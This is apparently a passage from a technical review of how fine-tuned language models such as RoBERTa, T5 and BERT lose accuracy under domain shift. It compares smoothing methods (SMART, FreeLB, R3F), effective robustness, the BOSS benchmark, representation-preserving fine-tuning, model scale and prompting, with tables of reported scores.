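Calderon and colleagues measured both drops in more than 14,000 domain shifts, using 21 models and seven tasks. Each task had five or six domains with the same amount of training data, so every domain could serve as both source and target. The shifts were natural, such as from book reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large on the first four tasks and T5-large on the other three.

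| Task | Same domain | Other domains | Worst source drop | Worst target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Sentiment about a named feature | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing questions | 77.4 | 77.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Summarising | 62.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Writing titles | 66.5 | 65.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

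The average drop was 3 points or less in six of the seven tasks. The exception was judging the opinion about one feature of a product, such as a laptop's battery, where models lost a third of their score.

In five of the seven tasks, the difference in difficulty between the domains explained at least 75% of the variance in fine-tuned models' source drops. This is partly because the source drop includes that difference by definition. Still, the size of a source drop mostly reflects which domain the researcher picked. The target drop avoids this problem, but it requires labelled training data from the new domain, which people who deploy a model often lack.

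The study's results also indirectly test the idea behind the Wasserstein bound, that models lose more accuracy in more distant domains. Calderon and colleagues measured the distance between domains by comparing how often each word occurs (the Jensen–Shannon divergence). For fine-tuned models, the correlation between this distance and the target drop was 0.73 for sentiment and 0.54 for opinions about features, but no more than 0.38 in the other five tasks. The weak correlations suggest that distance predicts the loss in accuracy poorly when the loss is small. They don't contradict the Wasserstein bound, which is only an upper limit on the loss and uses distances in embedding space rather than word frequencies.

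### Better everywhere or more robust

A smoothed model may do better in a new domain only because it does better in general, as was largely true of JacHess. Effective robustness corrects for this. To measure it, researchers take the scores of many ordinarily fine-tuned models in the familiar and new domains and convert each score s to log(s/(1 − s)), which makes the relationship between the two domains roughly straight. They then plot the converted scores and fit a line. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which its score in the new domain exceeds what the line predicts from its score in the familiar one.

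Suppose ordinary models that score 85 on familiar texts tend to score 60 on unfamiliar ones, and those that score 88 tend to score 63. If smoothing raises a model's scores from 85 and 60 to 88 and 63, the model does better in both domains, but its effective robustness is still zero.

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, applied this measure to more than 350 models. The familiar domain was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the 15 unfamiliar datasets ranged from Amazon reviews to medical articles. FreeLB, RXF (the family of random-noise methods that includes R3F) and methods that train only a small number of added weights had no noticeable effective robustness. The models' scores on familiar questions largely determined their scores on unfamiliar ones, just as loss in the training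 domain predicted loss on program code in the study of 108 small models.

Measuring effective robustness requires a stable linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar examples, and some tasks don't have one. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time and the amount of training data, and found a V-shaped relationship for natural language inference. As models improved on familiar examples, they first got worse on unfamiliar ones and then better. The researchers suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words that two sentences share, and only later learn the task itself.

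### BOSS and the choice of harder shifts

Yuan and colleagues built the BOSS benchmark because they thought earlier tests of distribution shift were too easy. Many studies trained on SST and tested on IMDb, or the reverse, as the JacHess experiments did. Both datasets consist of film reviews. When Yuan and colleagues averaged the representations of each dataset's texts, the two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.85, one of the highest among the seven sentiment datasets they compared. They also trained a T5 model on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb, so moving to film reviews appeared to cost nothing. (IMDb has no neutral reviews, which makes it easier than the three-way Amazon task.)

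BOSS has five tasks and twenty datasets. For each task, models train on one large and varied dataset and are tested on three others. The test sets had to come from different sources, have low similarity to the training set, and cause large drops in accuracy. The last requirement selects for source drop, so BOSS probably favours datasets that would be hard for any model. Calderon and colleagues make this criticism of challenge sets in general.

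Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five methods meant to improve robustness: FreeLB, label smoothing, random word edits, a loss that gives more weight to difficult examples, and an ensemble designed to ignore known shortcuts. The scores in the table are averages over each task's three unfamiliar datasets.

| Task and training data | Unfamiliar datasets | Plain | FreeLB | Label smoothing |
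|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (Amazon) | DynaSent, SemEval, SST | 57.5 | 57.5 | 56.6 |
| Toxicity (Civil Comments) | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen | 63.4 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| Inference (MNLI) | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI | 45.5 | 46.9 | 46.2 |
| Names (Few-NERD) | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT | 54.2 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA | 50.8 | 51.9 | 49.8 |

FreeLB did better than plain fine-tuning on 9 of the 15 unfamiliar datasets and gained 0.9 points on average. Label smoothing did better on 7 and lost 0.2 points on average. Yuan and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that no method works consistently across all the datasets of a task.

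Much of FreeLB's small average gain comes from one dataset, AdvCivil, where it had its largest improvement, 6.1 points. Without AdvCivil, the average gain is 0.5 points. Yuan and colleagues made AdvCivil by running word attacks on comments from the training domain, so it tests a worst-case change rather than a new domain. The toxicity scores are also uncertain, because the paper gives two AdvCivil scores for plain fine-tuning, 57.5 and 50.7.

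### Smoothing methods under domain shift

*Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model Robustness* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the results of fine-tuning BERT-base with each of three penalties. The first penalises the Jacobian of the label probabilities. The second penalises the change in those probabilities when random noise is added, and the third penalises the change under a perturbation chosen to make that change as large as possible, much as SMART does. Both kinds of perturbation move each token's embedding by 0.001. The paper tests three measures of change for each kind, and the table includes a selection of these combinations.

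| | SQuAD 2.0 | BioASQ (medical) | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 76.5 | 57.1 | 92.3 | 87.7 |
| Jacobian penalty | 74.2 | 60.8 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Random noise, Hellinger distance | 77.6 | 60.0 | 93.0 | 88.7 |
| Worst case, Kullback–Leibler | 78.9 | 60.1 | 93.1 | 86.7 |
| Worst case, Jensen–Shannon | 79.3 | 61.8 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| Plain BERT-large | 81.8 | 63.5 | 93.5 | 88.3 |

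The models in the BioASQ column were trained on SQuAD 2.0, and those in the IMDb column on SST-2. In this selection, every smoothing method raised scores on BioASQ's medical questions by 3 to 5 points. For the perturbation methods, much of that gain was already present on SQuAD. The best of them gained 2.8 points on SQuAD and 4.7 on BioASQ, so the drop from SQuAD to BioASQ shrank by only 1.9 points.

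The Jacobian penalty is the clearest case of a smaller drop, because it lowered the SQuAD score and raised the BioASQ score. However, SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions and this version of BioASQ does not, so a model that declared fewer questions unanswerable would lose points on SQuAD and gain them on BioASQ without being any better at medicine. Cheng, Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained with the penalty handle unanswerable questions badly.

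On IMDb the effects were small and inconsistent. Random noise helped with all three measures of change, but the worst-case perturbation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence scored a point lower than plain fine-tuning. That combination had the best results on questions and sentence pairs built to mislead models, raising accuracy on one such set from 58.4% to 67.7%.

Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *ROAST*, found the same split with SMART itself. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on film-review sentiment and on inference, then measured average accuracy on datasets from other domains (five for sentiment, seven for inference) and on a mixture of adversarial texts. The last three rows of the table show methods that keep the model close to its pretrained state.

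| | New domains, sentiment | New domains, inference | Adversarial, sentiment | Adversarial, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.8 | 64.3 | 66.3 | 48.6 |
| SMART | 91.5 | 63.3 | 70.1 | 52.3 |
| FreeLB | 91.9 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 49.5 |
| R3F | 91.8 | 63.5 | 69.1 | 50.3 |
| Penalty on moving the weights | 92.2 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 49.0 |
| Classifier first, then all weights | 91.9 | 64.7 | 72.5 | 48.8 |
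| ROAST | 92.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 | 51.3 |

SMART gained almost 4 points on adversarial texts in both tasks, but lost 0.3 and 1.0 points in new domains. R3F gained 2.8 and 1.7 points on adversarial texts and nothing in new domains. The adversarial gains may be too high, since some of these texts were created by attacking ordinary fine-tuned models rather than the smoothed ones. The differences in new domains are about as large as the variation between the three random seeds. But the tests were precise enough to detect a gain in new domains as large as the apparent gain on adversarial texts.

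SMART has also been tested on translation. In *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models*, Grosso, Ratnamogan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two multilingual models, M2M100 and mBART50, on English-to-French medical texts. They wanted the models to learn medical language without getting worse at general text or other language pairs. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations.

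| | M2M100, medical | M2M100, general | mBART50, medical | mBART50, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.9 | 28.6 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.1 | 26.9 | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| With SMART | 35.9 | 26.4 | 30.3 | 26.1 |

SMART did worse than plain fine-tuning in all four columns. Across all the language pairs, it did worse in 22 of 24 comparisons and better in the other two by less than a point. According to the abstract, an adversarial loss accounts for part of the method's success, but in the conclusion Grosso and colleagues recommend simple fine-tuning with the embeddings frozen. In SMART's favour, they report that its results depended less on the choice of learning rate, which would help anyone who can't run a long search.

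Hua, Li and colleagues (2022) report a more favourable result in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*. They found that LNSR, which penalises the effect of noise on every later layer, can improve performance on unseen domains.

Methods other than smoothing can also affect performance on adversarial texts and in new domains differently. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) compares ways of changing the training data on three tasks. Training on several datasets at once raised accuracy in new domains on all three tasks, but resistance to attacks on only two. Data augmentation raised resistance to attacks on all three, but accuracy in new domains on only two.

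### Staying close to the pretrained model

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues offered a different explanation for failures in new domains. Fine-tuning usually puts a new classifier with random weights on top of a pretrained model. The classifier's early errors are large, and training corrects them partly by changing the representations of the training texts. The representations of texts from other domains don't change in the same way, so the classifier fits the altered representations but makes errors on the others. On this account, a model needs to keep its pretrained representations, whether or not the map from texts to representations is smooth.

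The simplest remedy is to train the classifier alone first, so that its errors are already small when the other weights start to change. In the comparison by Kim, Mao and colleagues, this raised accuracy in new domains by 0.1 and 0.4 points on the two tasks. Penalizing the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones raised it by 0.4 and 0.7 points. Unlike SMART and R3F, both methods improved accuracy on both tasks, but gains this small could be due to chance.

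Kim, Mao and colleagues also used CKA to measure how far fine-tuning moves the representations, and found that stronger perturbations of the embeddings moved them farther from the pretrained ones. If this distortion harms performance in new domains, training on perturbed embeddings may lose some of the benefit of smoothness there. ROAST is designed to avoid this by combining perturbed embeddings with selective updates. At each step it updates only a random sample of the weights, favouring those with the largest gradients for the task. In new domains, it had the best result for sentiment but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for inference.

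The strongest recent evidence about this account comes from *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026). Yang and Park pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. The runs differed only in their random seeds. They then fine-tuned each model to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups.

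The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Models whose weights changed less during fine-tuning tended to do better (a correlation of −0.40), as the distortion account predicts.

Yang and Park also added a penalty for moving the representations during fine-tuning:

‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h is the fifth layer's representation and h₀ is the same model's representation at an earlier point, which they updated periodically. With this penalty, models with good representations still learned the task. Models with poor ones could no longer fit even the familiar examples, although most had done so easily without the penalty. So staying close to the pretrained model helps only if pretraining left it with a representation that suits the task.

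Part of the experiment was repeated on Pythia language models, using invented facts about people, cities and countries. The models learned each fact separately and were then tested on questions that required combining two of them. In the worst of ten Pythia-160M models, plain fine-tuning gave 22.2% accuracy. Holding the representations near their original values gave 24.4% to 29.1%, and pulling them towards those of a better model at a deep layer gave 40.3%.

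In Pythia-410M, holding the representations in place beat plain fine-tuning in 12 of 18 settings, and pulling them towards those of a better model beat it in 36 of 36. Combining facts is a different problem from reading reviews of a new kind of product, and these models are very small. Even so, the choice of representation mattered several times as much as holding it in place.

More pretraining doesn't necessarily make a model easier to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive to any change in its weights as pretraining goes on. Research on flat minima studies the same kind of sensitivity,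 which is different from sensitivity to changes in the text.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem by moving gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. The results suggest that the damage depends partly on how training moves from one loss to the other. The method smooths the training schedule and does not directly control the geometry of the representations.

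Results from image classifiers also support limiting how much fine-tuning changes the representations. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), averaging the weights of several models worked best for networks pretrained on ImageNet. For networks pretrained on two much larger collections, training only the final classifier, which leaves the representations unchanged, worked best.

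### Scale and prompting

The BOSS results allow a rough comparison of smoothing with two alternatives, using a larger model and prompting without fine-tuning. The next table gives the average change in points from plain fine-tuning of T5-large for sentiment, inference and question answering. Together, these tasks have three familiar datasets and nine unfamiliar ones.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
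| FreeLB | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Label smoothing | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning of a T5 four times as large | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| Prompting GPT-3.5 with instructions only | −12.6 | +7.5 |

The larger T5 gained four times as much as FreeLB did on unfamiliar data. Prompting GPT-3.5 gained even more, but the results varied widely. GPT-3.5 beat the fine-tuned model by 27 points on both DynaSent and SearchQA, but lost to it by 16 on NewsQA. Yuan and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5's training data may have included these datasets, so nobody knows which were unfamiliar to it. GPT-3.5 also differs from T5 in size, data and training, so the gain can't be attributed to prompting alone.

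Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4, which like GPT-3.5 is now long out of date, with four solved examples in the prompt. For GPT-4, a domain shift meant only that the examples came from a different domain than the question. On sentiment analysis, it scored 95.2 with examples from the same domain and 94.7 with examples from another, while the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 to 91.7 when the domain changed. On question answering, however, the fine-tuned model still led GPT-4 by 12 points in other domains.

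Model size has a less certain effect on robustness than on accuracy. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models' performance dropped less when the domain changed, especially in classification. Awadalla and colleagues measured effective robustness, which adjusts for a model's score on familiar data, and found no strong link between it and size in BERT and GPT-2. They could not isolate the effect of pretraining data because the model families were pretrained on different texts.

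Of their models, only those that had seen few or no examples of the task were clearly above the line. The best prompted model did about as well on unfamiliar questions as the best fine-tuned one, although it scored more than 10 points lower on SQuAD. When they fine-tuned GPT models on 1,024 examples instead of 16, the models got better at SQuAD but their effective robustness fell.
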